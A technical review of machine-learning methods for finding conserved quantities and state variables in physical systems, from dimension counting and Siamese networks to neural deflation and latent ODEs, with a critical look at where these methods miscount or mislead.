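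The chemical pattern forms on a ring where two substances react and diffuse, and its state is described by 100 numbers. The pattern oscillates chaotically but stays in the same place, and its position on the ring is the conserved quantity. A ring needs two coordinates to embed smoothly, so the method counts two conserved quantities instead of one. Lu and colleagues noticed this by plotting the coordinates, and they suggest cross-checking the count with an estimate of intrinsic dimension. They discarded the first 300 time units because the system loses information about its starting state as it settles.

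The waves obey the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which has infinitely many conserved quantities. The method represented each wave by the distribution of two local features, the height and the difference in height between neighbouring grid points. Only three of the conserved quantities depend solely on the height and its slope, and the method found all three: the total height, the total squared height, and a third that combines the cubed height with the squared slope. The agreement is impressive, but the choice of features largely determined how many laws were found. Adding the second difference as a feature should reveal more.

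In the planetary experiment, the relevant coordinates were 1, 2 and 6, because coordinates 3 to 5 repeated information in the first two. The count depends on the cutoff, staying at 2 over one wide range of cutoffs and at 3 over another. The researchers chose a cutoff of 0.6 because it worked in all of their experiments, for which they already knew the answers.

### Every system has extra laws nearby

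The definition used so far requires a conserved quantity to stay constant along every trajectory. If it only has to stay constant while the system remains in some small region, then every system with a d-dimensional state space has d − 1 independent conserved quantities, the most possible. Trajectories pass through a small box in the state space side by side, and each passage can be labeled by the point where the trajectory enters. That point has d − 1 coordinates, which all stay constant until the trajectory leaves the box. The flow-box theorem makes this precise near any state where the system is not at rest.

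Local conservation laws usually fail to hold everywhere when a trajectory leaves a region and re-enters it at a different place. A planet always re-enters at the same place, so all three of its local laws hold everywhere. Only energy is conserved everywhere for a chaotic double pendulum, because its trajectory re-enters at different places.

Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2026), in *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws*, followed this loss in the double pendulum. They trained networks to find independent constants inside a box centred on a state with both arms hanging down and the upper arm moving slowly, and then enlarged the box. In the smallest boxes they found three laws. The third failed before the box was large enough to include the resting state. The second stayed accurate until the box contained states with enough energy to swing the lower arm upright, and then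 deteriorated gradually, with no sharp boundary. The places where it failed did not match a standard map of the chaotic regions.

A count of laws therefore applies to a particular region of states, length of time and resolution. *AI Poincaré 2.0* (2022) avoids assuming that trajectories are ergodic by working from the differential equations, but it too samples a limited region of states. *Data-Driven Discovery of Conservation Laws from Trajectories via Neural Deflation* (Chen, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2024) counts laws from trajectories by training networks for one law after another.

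### Nearly conserved quantities and periodic orbits

If gravity fell off as 1/r^(2+ε) instead of 1/r², the planet's ellipse would slowly turn, by about 180ε degrees per revolution for a nearly circular orbit. With ε = 0.001, the direction of the ellipse changes by less than 2° in ten orbits, and a method with a noise scale of 0.1 will still count three laws. After 2,000 orbits the ellipse has made a full turn, the trajectory has filled a two-dimensional surface, and only energy and angular momentum remain. Liu and Tegmark found that the third law disappears from the count after roughly 1/ε orbits. They found the same effect for a close pair of stars orbiting a distant third, where the pair's own energy and angular momentum added two laws to the count until the distant star's pull had changed them.

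They present such cases as discoveries, which is fair, since a quantity that holds for a thousand orbits is physically interesting. But the count alone does not distinguish it from an exact law. That takes longer runs, and Carpintero shows that these may have to be very long. One of his orbits was a slowly turning ellipse, and pairs of close points gave it a dimension of 1.15 instead of 2. In another model galaxy, some chaotic orbits had a measured dimension of about 2.4, which would mean 1.6 conserved quantities. The one he examined closely was switching between several nearly regular motions, and the estimate averaged over them.

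Periodic orbits can add extra conservation laws to the count, however long the run. When Liu and Tegmark released the double pendulum from rest with both arms at about 65°, it repeated the same motion, and the count rose to three. That trajectory is a closed curve, but nearby ones are not, so no new quantity is conserved for the system as a whole. The remedy is to repeat the count from slightly different starting points, where it stays at three for the planet but drops for the double pendulum.

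### Short runs and many dimensions

A trajectory needs roughly (R/L)^(D−1) turns to fill a D-dimensional region of size R with no gap wider than L. For R/L = 10, a closed curve takes one turn, a two-dimensional surface 10, the double pendulum's three-dimensional region 100 and the three-body problem's six-dimensional region 100,000. Liu and Tegmark's three-body run had 200,000 time steps, which would leave two steps per turn, so the trajectory cannot have filled its region that densely.

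AI Poincaré still found the right count, probably because its pull network is a smooth function that cannot follow thousands of separate strands and instead learns the smooth surface that runs through them. The measured loss at L = 0.1 was 0.0068, which is consistent with this explanation, since a network that had learned the individual strand would have had a loss of about 0.00125. This smoothness is useful, but it depends on the network and its training, so a larger network trained for longer might give a higher count on the same data.

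Carpintero counted pairs of points to estimate the dimension of 3,472 orbits in a simulated galaxy, and the results agreed with those of other methods on 72%. Of the 313 orbits that the other methods classified as partly chaotic, which have a dimension of 4, pair counting agreed on only 38 and assigned 235 a dimension of 3, which implies one conservation law too many. Most of those he inspected stay close to a regular surface for a long time before leaving it. He points out that an astronomer interested only in that period could reasonably treat them as regular.

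### Systems that lose energy

All five of Liu and Tegmark's test systems conserve energy. They note that a count of zero rules out energy conservation, but a positive count does not establish it. A pendulum that loses half its amplitude on each swing traces a spiral with widely separated turns. The spiral is a curve, so its dimension is 1 and the count is 2 − 1 = 1, although the energy is falling fast. The constant being counted identifies which spiral the pendulum is on. If the pendulum loses only 1% of its amplitude per swing, a short run looks like a thin ring and also gives a count of one, but this count refers to the energy. In a long run, the turns lie closer together than the noise scale and fill a disc, so the count drops to zero.

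This matters for learned dynamics models because the ordinary network that Greydanus and colleagues trained on a frictionless spring produced an inward spiral. A count of one from such a rollout could mean that the network nearly conserves energy or that it loses energy quickly. For a spring, plotting the known energy along the rollout shows which is true. If a system's conserved quantities are unknown, one can compare rollouts of different lengths or apply Lu and colleagues' method to the late part of many rollouts. If all the rollouts end at rest, their late parts are identical and the method finds no conserved quantities.

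## Training networks to find functions that stay constant

Counting dimensions shows how many conserved quantities a system has but not what they are. Another approach that needs no labels produces the quantity itself. It trains a network H that takes a state x and outputs one number, and it penalises any change in that number along a trajectory:

loss = average of (H(x at the next step) − H(x))²

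The network H is separate from any dynamics model, and it takes the system's states as input rather than a model's hidden states. If H learns a function that stays constant, this shows that the motion conserves something, but it does not show whether a dynamics model that produced the motion represents the conserved quantity.

A network can reduce this loss to zero by outputting the same value for every state, but that solution is useless. Shrinking the output also lowers the loss, since dividing H by 1,000 divides the loss by a million. Every method of this kind therefore needs an extra requirement that constant functions fail.

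### Telling trajectories apart

Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks*, trained on pairs of states. Half of the pairs came from one trajectory at two different times, and half from two different trajectories. A Siamese network applies the same smaller network f to both states and compares the results:

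F = sigmoid(w·(f(x) − f(x′))² + b)

F is the estimated probability that the two states belong to different trajectories, and training adjusts w and b along with f. The loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability assigned to the correct answer). If f has the same value for every state, F is the same for all pairs and the loss cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69, the loss from assigning probability 1/2 to each answer. To lower the loss further, f has to be nearly equal along a trajectory and differ between trajectories, as a conserved quantity does.

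They trained this network on the positions and velocities of planets in a plane, with 50,000 pairs of each kind, and it classified about 97% of new pairs correctly. To identify f, they fitted polynomials in the inputs to its output. The linear fit had an R² of 0 and the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.994. The quadratic was −403.7·x·v_y + 402.4·y·v_x plus terms with coefficients below 5, so f was the angular momentum times a constant. The output was uncorrelated with energy, although energy would also have separated the pairs.

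They then simulated planets that all had the same angular momentum. The network was about 99% accurate on these, and its output now followed the energy. Polynomials in position and velocity could not express the energy, because it contains 1/r. The regression recovered the formula only when they added 1/r to its inputs, with an R² of about 0.91. So this result depended on knowing the first conservation law well enough to hold angular momentum fixed, and on knowing to include 1/r in the regression.

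The same method can indicate when no invariants remain to be found. In another experiment, the pairs were measurements of one event by observers moving at different speeds, and f learned the spacetime interval x² + y² + z² − t², which is the same for all such observers. When every event had the same interval, accuracy dropped to 57%, as it should, because there is no other invariant. However, Wetzel and colleagues caution that a network too weak to learn an invariant would fail in the same way.

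### Adding noise to the trajectory

Ha and Jeong (2021), in *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning*, introduced ConservNet, which replaces the comparison between trajectories with a comparison between real and perturbed states:

loss = sum over trajectories of Var(F(x)) + |Q − Var(F(x + ε))|

Here F is the network's output, Var is the variance over the points of one trajectory, ε is random noise with a length of at most 1, and Q is 1. In practice, the loss used standard deviations instead of variances. A constant function has zero variance with or without noise, so its loss is Q on every trajectory. A conserved quantity can have a lower loss, because noise moves the points off the surface where its value is constant.

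The noise term also affects which function of the energy the network learns. For example, the trajectories of a mass on a spring are circles. Small noise ε changes F by about ∇F·ε, so the term is lowest when the gradient of F has the same length on every circle. The gradient of the energy is longer on larger circles, while the gradient of the amplitude √(2E) always has length 1, so training should favour the amplitude. Ha and Jeong judge success by the Pearson correlation with the true invariant. If the amplitudes are uniform between 0 and 1, a network that learned the amplitude exactly would have a correlation of 0.97 with the energy rather than 1, even though the amplitude is also conserved.

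ConservNet needed only 2,000 data points, for example 20 trajectories of 100 points each. Its output correlated strongly with the known invariant in three artificial formulas, a predator–prey model and the planet. For the planet, it too found angular momentum first, and energy only once angular momentum was fixed. It handled measurement noise better than a Siamese network, and it also handled irrelevant inputs, on which the Siamese network overfitted badly.

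Because the loss never compares trajectories, the network can be trained on just one. Ha and Jeong trained ConservNet on 6.54 seconds of a real double pendulum's motion and tested it on the next 1.64 seconds. The output stayed flat on the test stretch and fluctuated on noisy copies of it. This is encouraging but not strong evidence that the network learned the energy. A few seconds of motion form a curve in the pendulum's four-dimensional state space, and countless functions are constant along that curve but vary around it. The test stretch rules out only those that stop being constant soon after the training data end. Ha and Jeong also compared maps of the output with the ideal energy, but only by eye, and friction meant the real energy was not quite constant.

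### Gradients perpendicular to the motion

*AI Poincaré 2.0*, by Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark, works from the equations of motion, dx/dt = f(x), instead of trajectories. Its loss penalises any departure from the condition ∇H·f = 0:

loss = average over states of (∇H·f)² / (|∇H|²·|f|²)

This is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradient and the motion. Shrinking H does not change the angle, so it does not lower the loss. A constant function has zero gradient, so its loss is 0/0 instead of 0. For comparison, a gradient in a random direction gives an average loss of 1/s for a system with s state variables, or 0.5 for the spring.

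This loss can be close to zero even for a quantity that slowly changes. If friction is added to the spring, so that dp/dt = −q − γp with γ = 0.01, the mass loses about 6% of its energy in every cycle. But the value of the loss for the energy is only about (3/8)γ², or 0.00004, because the motion is always at a small angle to the circle of constant energy. When Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark trained a network on this system, the loss nearly vanished and the network learned a function of the amplitude.

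For a damped system such as a pendulum, the exact invariant is a label for the spiral that the trajectory follows. When the damping γ is small, this label changes so rapidly with amplitude that a smooth network cannot represent it. One view is that the bias towards smooth functions is an advantage, because physicists would rather find an almost conserved energy than an unreadable exact invariant. That is reasonable, as long as nobody takes a tiny loss as proof that the quantity stays constant over hundreds of cycles.

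### Any function of the energy is an equally good answer

If the energy E is constant along every trajectory, then so are 3E + 5, E² and eᴱ. Mebratie, Nather and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Learning Conservation Laws of Dynamical systems* that any function of conserved quantities is also conserved. A network that outputs eᴱ has therefore met its training objective, but the linear correlation between its output and E would understate its success.

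Rank correlation deals with this as long as the learned function always rises or always falls with the energy. It fails if the function rises over some energies and falls over others. For energies spread evenly between 0 and 1, (E − ½)² is conserved but has a rank correlation of 0 with E. *AI Poincaré 2.0* uses a more general check, plotting the learned function against a candidate such as the amplitude. If the learned function depends only on the candidate, the points lie on a curve, which can have any shape.

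Both checks need a candidate, and for an unknown system the researcher has none. Symbolic regression on the network's output can suggest one, but the formula for a distorted energy may be much longer than the formula for the energy itself. The search in *AI Poincaré 2.0* avoids this problem by not using the network's output. It goes through possible formulas from shortest to longest and tests each against the equations of motion at ten states. It rejects a formula if the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the motion exceeds 0.0001 at any of them. The search therefore reaches simple versions of a law before distorted ones. It found 16 of the 21 formulas that the paper lists (the caption gives the total as 20). One that it missed was the direction of a planet's elliptical orbit, because the formula was too long.

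Mebratie and colleagues get an explicit formula directly by fitting a polynomial that stays constant along each trajectory. They set its value on the first trajectory to 1 and solve for its values on the rest. This rules out the function that is 0 everywhere but not the one that is 1 everywhere, so they advise choosing starting points where the values do not cluster around 1.

### A discovery network that receives the energy

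Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, a course project at Yale, compared several such networks on a projectile, a pendulum and a spring. Their loss rules out the constant function by requiring the output f to vary between starting states x₀:

loss = average of (f(x at the next step) − f(x))² + λ·max(0, ε − Var(f(x₀)))

Most of the networks also had an alignment loss, the average squared difference between f(x₀) and the true energy E(x₀), after rescaling both to mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the squared correlation between each network's output and the energy:

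| Network | Energy labels | Projectile | Pendulum | Spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery network | none | 0.711 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Discovery network | at the start | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Polynomial, short training | at the start | 0.996 | 0.781 | 0.956 |
| Separate kinetic and potential parts | at the start | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

A network can learn the energy by ordinary regression from the labels in Bukowski and colleagues' alignment loss. The loss uses only one state per trajectory, but there were up to 500,000 pendulum trajectories, and their starting states covered the range of the motion. Bukowski and colleagues describe the loss as weak supervision because it uses so few states per trajectory and has a weight of only 0.2. However, the 0.996 is not the result of unsupervised discovery. A run with the alignment loss alone would show whether the conservation loss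 contributed anything.

The results without labels are harder to interpret. Bukowski and colleagues conclude that many functions stay constant and that the labels are needed to select the energy. Their explanation fits the projectile, whose horizontal velocity is also constant, but a pendulum conserves only its energy and functions of it. For the pendulum, a squared correlation near 0 with the energy therefore means either that the output both falls and rises as the energy increases, like (E − ½)², or that it is not conserved.

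The second possibility is plausible because the time step was only 0.005. The spring's position is not conserved, but its average squared change in one step is only 0.00025 times its variance. A network that output the position would incur almost no penalty, and the position is uncorrelated with the energy if the mass is equally often on either side. Bukowski and colleagues don't report how much the unlabelled output varied over a whole trajectory, which would resolve the question. Measuring changes over many steps instead of one would penalise such solutions much more.

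The polynomial network's results show how much the outcome can depend on training. The network outputs a weighted sum of fixed terms that include ω² and cos θ, so it can represent the pendulum's energy exactly. It scored 0.781 after 256 epochs on 20,000 trajectories and 0.9998 after 512 epochs on a million. In the shorter run, it learned mainly the ω² term and missed cos θ. A sparse regression of the true energy on the same kind of terms gave the exact formula, so the failure came from the optimiser. Training began with a 200-epoch warm-up, presumably of the learning rate. If the shorter run included it, only 56 epochs remained after it. The longer run had both more epochs and more data, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

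### How badly the diffusion model conserves energy

Bukowski and colleagues also trained a diffusion model, which produces each change of state by removing noise in stages. Its pendulum trajectories were accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.00034. But the energy along each trajectory had a standard deviation of 0.023, 36,000 times the 0.00000063 in the simulated data. The ratio was 7,500 for the projectile and 23,000 for the spring.

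These ratios make the model look worse than it is. The true energy is constant, so the denominator is only the simulator's numerical error, and a less precise simulator would have produced a smaller ratio. It is fairer to compare the model's error with the spread of energies across pendulums. If the starting angles and velocities were uniform over the stated ranges, those energies have a standard deviation of about 3.3, and 0.023 is 0.7% of that. That 0.023 is also roughly what the prediction error implies, since a mean squared error of 0.00034 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 in the state, if the units are the original ones, and the energy gradient can have a magnitude of about 10. Each trajectory lasted only one time unit, or half a swing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the energy drifts over longer runs.

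The model fluctuated this much even though it had help. After each step, the researchers moved the state towards the starting energy, as measured by the network with separate kinetic and potential parts:

x ← x − (H(x) − H₀)·∇H/|∇H|²

A squared correlation of 0.9999 means that H, the learned energy, can be off by about 1% of the spread in energies, or 0.033. A correction based on H probably could not hold the true energy much steadier than 0.023. The accuracy of H may therefore have limited the result more than the diffusion model or the softness of the correction, which Bukowski and colleagues blame.

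### Learning one law after another

Most systems have several conserved quantities, but a second network trained from a new random start often learns a function g(E) of the first quantity E. A new quantity must be functionally independent of E, which can be checked by comparing gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient of g(E) is g′(E)·∇E, which is parallel to ∇E at every state. Several conserved quantities are independent if, at almost every state, no gradient is a weighted sum of the others.

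*AI Poincaré 2.0* trains as many networks as there are state variables, all together, and adds a penalty to the loss equal to 0.02 times the average squared cosine between their gradients. For the spring, two networks that both learn the energy have a total loss of 0.02. If one of them instead learned a function whose gradient pointed along the motion, the penalty would be zero but the conservation loss would be 0.5. Both networks therefore learn the energy. The method then counts the independent gradients and correctly finds one conservation law.

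Zhu, Zhang and Kevrekidis (2023), in *Machine learning independent conservation laws through neural deflation*, object that independent gradients need not be perpendicular. For a mass held by equal springs in the x and y directions, the energy of the x motion and the angular momentum L are independent, but the dot product of their gradients is L, which is usually not zero. Even the correct laws therefore have a positive loss, so the size of the loss does not show whether training has succeeded.

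Their alternative, neural deflation, has three steps:

1. Train one network on the conservation loss from *AI Poincaré 2.0*, then freeze it.
2. Train the next network on the same conservation loss divided by (independence)^α. Independence is the average squared length of the part of the new unit gradient that is perpendicular to all the earlier gradients. It is 0 for a copy, so copying makes the denominator vanish.
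3. Repeat until the loss on fresh states jumps, typically by several orders of magnitude. The networks trained before the jump are the conservation laws.

The spring example shows where the jump comes from. If the second network's gradient makes an angle φ with the gradient of the energy, its conservation loss and its independence are both sin²φ. With α = 1, their ratio is 1 for every function, so training cannot lower it, and the count of conserved quantities stops at one. With α = ½, the ratio is |sin φ|, which training can push towards 0 by making the second network almost a copy of the first. This may be why Zhu and colleagues saw a smaller jump with α = ½ than with α = 1.

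### Laws in involution

The original form of neural deflation adds another condition, that the conserved quantities be in involution. In a Hamiltonian system, any function of the state generates a motion through Hamilton's equations. For example, the energy generates the motion in time, and the angular momentum generates rotation. Two quantities are in involution if each stays constant under the motion that the other generates. Zhu and colleagues add a penalty for every earlier conserved quantity with which the new one is not in involution.

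A planet orbiting in a plane has three independent conserved quantities, but at most two can be in involution, because rotation changes the direction of the ellipse. Counting only quantities in involution can therefore give a lower number than dimension counting. That number is at most half the number of state variables, and a system that reaches this maximum is integrable, so it cannot be chaotic.

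On the Toda lattice, a ring of particles joined by exponential springs, neural deflation found the correct number of conservation laws, one per particle, for rings of 5 to 10 particles. On a related chain, the Fermi–Pasta–Ulam–Tsingou (FPUT) system, it found only one of the two laws. It missed the total momentum, a plain sum of state variables that the whitening step of Liu and Tegmark's counting method would detect. *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves* (2025), a review, describes neural deflation as consistently recovering complete sets of laws, but the FPUT result is an exception.

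### Right counts for the wrong reason

Zhu and colleagues also report six conservation laws in involution for three bodies moving under gravity in a plane, and conclude that the system is integrable. This is wrong because the three-body problem is a standard example of chaos. Its known conservation laws give at most four in involution: the energy, the two components of total momentum and the angular momentum about the centre of mass.

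The likely cause is the sampling region, where every position and momentum lies between −1000 and 1000. If the masses and the gravitational constant are 1, two bodies 1,000 units apart attract each other with a force of one millionth, while their momenta are in the hundreds. In almost all the sampled states, the bodies are practically free. Three free bodies in a plane conserve all six components of their momenta, and these are in involution, so the method would count six conserved quantities.

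Chen and colleagues documented the same problem when they extended neural deflation to trajectories. Their version estimates time derivatives from the recorded motion, fits a Hamiltonian neural network to them, and runs neural deflation on that network's equations. At least one law, the learned H, is thus present by design. The lattices in their tests had six particles:

| System | True number in involution | Found from the equations | Found from trajectories |
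|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on springs in two directions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Discrete sine-Gordon chain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toda lattice | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Calogero–Moser particles | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| FPUT chain | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Calogero–Moser particles move along a line and repel one another strongly at short range. With starting positions spread over 20,000 units, they interact only in brief collisions, which the estimated derivatives mostly miss. The Hamiltonian network therefore learned a system without forces, in which each particle's momentum stays constant. This gives six conservation laws, and the jump in the loss was even clearer than with the true equations. In a real collision, though, two particles exchange momenta, so none of the six individual momenta is conserved. Chen and colleagues could not detect the error from the count alone and found it by inspecting the learned Hamiltonian.

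### Laws that hold only in a region

Adriazola and colleagues used neural deflation to find the double pendulum's local conservation laws in larger and larger regions. They trained new networks for each region and dropped the involution condition, because local laws need not satisfy it.

Their simplest example is dx/dt = x, dy/dt = y, in which every point moves straight away from the origin and the ratio y/x stays constant along each ray. In square boxes centred on (2, 0), the loss stayed low for half-widths of 1.5 and 1.9. It rose sharply at 2.1 and 2.5, where the box contained the origin. All the rays meet at the origin, so a continuous function that is constant along each ray must have the same value on all of them. For motion in circles around the origin, the network still found x² + y² in the same boxes, so the failure is specific to the y/x law rather than to resting points in general.

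They also tested the Hénon–Heiles system, a simple model of a star's orbit in a galaxy, with four state variables and a parameter ε. In the range they studied, it has a second global law besides energy only at ε = −1/3. In small boxes they found three laws for every ε, as the flow-box theorem predicts, and the third failed when the box reached the resting state at the origin. The second law held in every box at ε = −1/3, as it should, but also at −0.3 and −0.2, where there is no second global law. It clearly failed from −0.1 upwards.

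Adriazola and colleagues explain the false survivals by computing the loss of the integrable system's exact second conservation law in neighbouring systems. The loss grows roughly in proportion to (ε + 1/3)², so it is about 100 times smaller at ε = −0.3 than at 0, and near ε = −1/3 it is too small to distinguish from training error. The loss squares a small angle, which is also why the damped spring's energy passes the test of *AI Poincaré 2.0*.

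There is no universal threshold for a low loss, so Adriazola and colleagues compare each candidate with the network that learned the energy, whose remaining loss must come from imperfect training. In the double pendulum, even that loss rose as the box grew. They stress that a candidate can survive in every tested region without being a global law. Following a candidate along a long trajectory would be a useful additional check, since a steady leak like the damped spring's is almost invisible at each state but adds up over many cycles.

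## Conservation laws in learned latent spaces

Counting dimensions and training a function to stay constant both require measurements of the state. A network that learns from video receives only pixels, so it has to form its own encoding of the state. Researchers usually read this encoding from a narrow layer. The layer's activations make up the latent vector, and the latent space is the space of all such vectors.

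If an encoder is smooth and gives every state its own latent vector, the set of latent vectors has the same intrinsic dimension as the set of states. Over a whole dataset with many starting points, this dimension equals the number of state variables. Over one long trajectory, it equals the number of state variables minus the number of conserved quantities. The difference between the two dimensions is therefore the number of conserved quantities. This count depends on which systems the dataset covers, as does the comparison of whole trajectories by Lu and colleagues. The count includes rod length as a conserved quantity if it varies between pendulums, and omits energy if all the pendulums have the same energy.

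### State variables from video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, made the whole-dataset measurement on videos. The work first appeared as the preprint *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021). Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network to predict the next frames of a video from the preceding ones, and record its latent vectors.
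2. Estimate the intrinsic dimension of these vectors with the Levina–Bickel estimator.
3. Round the estimate to an even number.
4. Train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the latent vectors to that many numbers. These are the candidate state variables.

The Levina–Bickel estimator calculates the dimension D of a point cloud from the distances T₁, T₂, …, T_k between each point and its k nearest neighbours. The number of points within a distance r grows as r^D, so for the neighbours closer than the kth, the ratios (T_j/T_k)^D behave like random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average of −ln of such numbers is 1, so the average of ln(T_k/T_j) is 1/D. The estimator inverts this average at each point and combines the estimates over the cloud.

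The neighbours have to come from other videos, or the estimator will measure the dimension of a single trajectory. The pendulum data contain 1,200 one-second videos of 60 frames each, which gives 72,000 states. If these states are spread evenly over a disc of radius R and the pendulum moves about 0.05R between frames, then about 180 states from other videos lie closer to a typical state than the next frame of its own video, so the estimator measures the dimension of the whole dataset.

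For the single pendulum, the method estimated 2.05 variables, and the true number is 2. The technology news site Motherboard reports that the estimates for all the known systems were within 1 of the truth. The method also gave 8 variables for an inflatable air dancer and 24 for a fire, but the true numbers are unknown. The estimate for the fire is the least certain, because distances between neighbouring points are a poor guide to the local shape of the data in so many dimensions. If 100,000 points fill a 24-dimensional cube evenly, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 0.8 side lengths away.

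An error of up to 1 in the estimated dimension is acceptable for counting state variables but not for counting conservation laws, because each law changes the dimension by 1. Rounding to an even number makes sense if state variables come in pairs of position and velocity, but it would hide a single law. The chaotic double pendulum's trajectory has dimension 3, which rounding would change to 2 or 4, implying two laws or none.

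The one-second videos are also too short for the trajectory measurement. A short recording traces only a one-dimensional curve through the double pendulum's four-dimensional state space, so the system would appear to have 4 − 1 = 3 conservation laws. Chen, Huang and colleagues did not attempt this count and mention conservation laws only as future work. They did recover energy from the compressed variables, but with a supervised regression probe trained on energy labels, which should succeed on any compression that keeps the full state.

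### Why a bottleneck is not a dimension

Another way to estimate the dimension, without neighbour distances, is to find the smallest autoencoder bottleneck that still reconstructs the data. Floryan and Graham (2022), in *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics*, show why this estimate can be too high. They trained an autoencoder with a one-number bottleneck on 20 points evenly spaced around a circle. It reproduced those points very well, but when they encoded and decoded 10,000 points around the same circle, the output had a gap, even though a circle is one-dimensional.

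A continuous encoder cannot assign a different number to every point on a circle. Its output must return to its starting value after one full trip around the circle, so it passes through the values in between at least twice. This limit is geometric, so more data or a larger network would not help. In general, a smooth n-dimensional surface can need up to 2n numbers to distinguish all its points.

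Subtracting the dimension of a trajectory from the dimension of the state space gives the number of conservation laws. Using the size of the smallest working bottleneck as the trajectory's dimension can give too few laws. A pendulum's trajectory is a closed loop, which is one-dimensional but needs a bottleneck of two numbers, so this method would give 2 − 2 = 0 laws, whereas neighbour distances would correctly give 2 − 1 = 1. The doughnut-shaped trajectory of a gently swinging double pendulum is two-dimensional but needs three numbers, so the bottleneck would give 4 − 3 = 1 law instead of two.

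Floryan and Graham divide the data into overlapping patches and train a separate autoencoder and dynamics model on each one. When the state reaches the edge of a patch, the prediction switches to the neighbouring patch's model. With three patches, their model of a point moving around a circle still predicted the motion well on the 25th lap.

### A pendulum's state space from predictive information

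*Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, by Martini, Abdelaleem, Gulati and Nemenman, uses the same pendulum videos, reduced to 28 × 28 greyscale pixels. Without reconstructing any frames, an encoder turns a window of consecutive frames into a latent vector of k numbers, and a small predictor estimates how that vector will change when the window moves forward by one frame. The network is trained to pick out the true next latent vector from a batch of 1,024 candidates. How well it does this gives an estimate of the mutual information between past and future, the number of bits that one provides about the other.

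They then increased k until the information stopped growing at k = 2, the pendulum's true number of state variables. They chose the number of frames per window the same way and again got 2. Probes recovered the angle accurately from one frame, but the error in angular velocity dropped sharply only with a second frame.

The two latent variables, learned without labels, reproduced the layout of the pendulum's state space. Angle varied around a ring and angular velocity varied outwards from its centre, so swings formed closed loops on one side of the ring and full rotations went all the way round. Martini and colleagues call this agreement unexpected. This match is better evidence than the number of coordinates alone, since a compression can have the right number of coordinates and still mix them together.

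With only two latent numbers, training often failed. A small nonlinear probe for the angle had an error of 0.28° on the best of ten training runs but 13.5° on average. With eight latent numbers, the average error was 0.23°, and the Levina–Bickel estimate of the dimension was still about 2. It therefore seems better to give the network extra latent numbers and measure the dimension afterwards than to fix the dimension with a narrow bottleneck.

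With 1,024 candidates, the information measure cannot exceed log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so for more complicated systems a plateau close to 10 bits might come from the estimator instead of the system. Martini and colleagues note that other applications may need larger batches or a different estimator.

When Martini and colleagues coloured the latent space by total energy, the lines of constant energy followed the trajectories. Any faithful map of angle and angular velocity would show this, because energy is a function of the two. They explicitly make no claim that the model learned conserved quantities accurately.

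### Symmetries and an invariant from a latent ODE

Wiemann and Melchior (2026), in *Data-driven Discovery of Lie Symmetries and First Integrals with Latent ODEs*, do look for the conserved quantity. An ODE is an ordinary differential equation, and here a network f supplies one for the latent vector, dz/dt = f(z). The method has five parts:

1. Train an encoder, a decoder and f to reproduce the recordings, and prune latent dimensions that the model does not need.
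2. Penalise any latent trajectory whose distance from the origin or speed varies, so that periodic motion becomes steady circling.
3. Fit several matrices A, each describing a small change z → z + εAz. A is a symmetry if it turns every solution into another solution, which requires J_f·Az = A·f(z) at every z. Here J_f is the matrix of derivatives of f.
4. Hold the total size of the matrices fixed while letting individual ones shrink to zero, then count the survivors.
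5. Train a network H with the loss from *AI Poincaré 2.0*, which makes its gradient perpendicular to the motion. A curve fitted to known energies then converts H to physical units.

| System | Latent dimensions | Symmetries found | Rank correlation of H with the true invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 6, pruned to 2 | 2 | 0.999 |
| Pendulum, measured state | 6, pruned to 2 | 1 | 0.998 |
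| Predator and prey | 20, pruned to 2 | 1 | 0.991 |
| Two separate pendulums | fixed at 4 | 2 | 0.978 |
| Particle sliding on a sphere | fixed at 6 | 3 | 0.997 |
| Pendulum, 32 × 32 video | 8, pruned to 2 | 1 | 0.995 |

All the symmetry counts match the expected ones, but they are not counts of conservation laws. The spring has two symmetries because moving a solution forward along its circle or enlarging the circle gives another solution. Enlarging the circle changes the energy, so Noether's theorem gives no conserved quantity for that symmetry. The particle on the sphere has three rotational symmetries and conserves three components of angular momentum, but Wiemann and Melchior report only one invariant for it.

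In the four systems with two latent dimensions, the penalties on radius and speed nearly guarantee the result. If every latent trajectory circles the origin at a constant radius, the radius is a conserved quantity. If the speed is also constant on each circle, rotation is a symmetry. Wiemann and Melchior's statement that the symmetry terms have much smaller weights than the data-fitting terms is true only of the matrix condition. Its weights are 0.1 to 0.3, against 1 for the data-fitting terms, while the radius and speed penalties have weights of 1 or 2.

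The model satisfied these penalties and still reproduced the recordings, which is informative because not every motion allows both. All trajectories of a damped pendulum end at the same resting state, so they would all need the same radius, and the encoder could not record their amplitudes.

Wiemann and Melchior applied their trained H to a damped pendulum. H fell by 13 times the noise level, whereas it varied by 1.6 times the noise level on fresh undamped data. H therefore responds to a real loss of energy and isn't constant for every input. But the model was trained only on undamped motion. A harder test would be to train the whole method on damped recordings and see whether it still reports an invariant.

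H also stayed nearly constant on recordings ten times as long as the training data. This adds little evidence, because a pendulum passes through the same states on every swing. Each result comes from a single training run. The method assumes nearly periodic orbits, so it does not cover chaotic systems.

The video experiment comes closest to finding a conserved quantity in a frozen representation. Wiemann and Melchior trained an encoder with eight latent numbers to reproduce the video, with all the symmetry terms switched off, then froze it and ran the full method on its latent vectors. H tracked the energy although it was trained without energy labels, so the frozen latents contained the information needed to compute it. The encoder also received the difference between successive frames, which gave it the velocity.

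### Why a first integral is not yet a Hamiltonian

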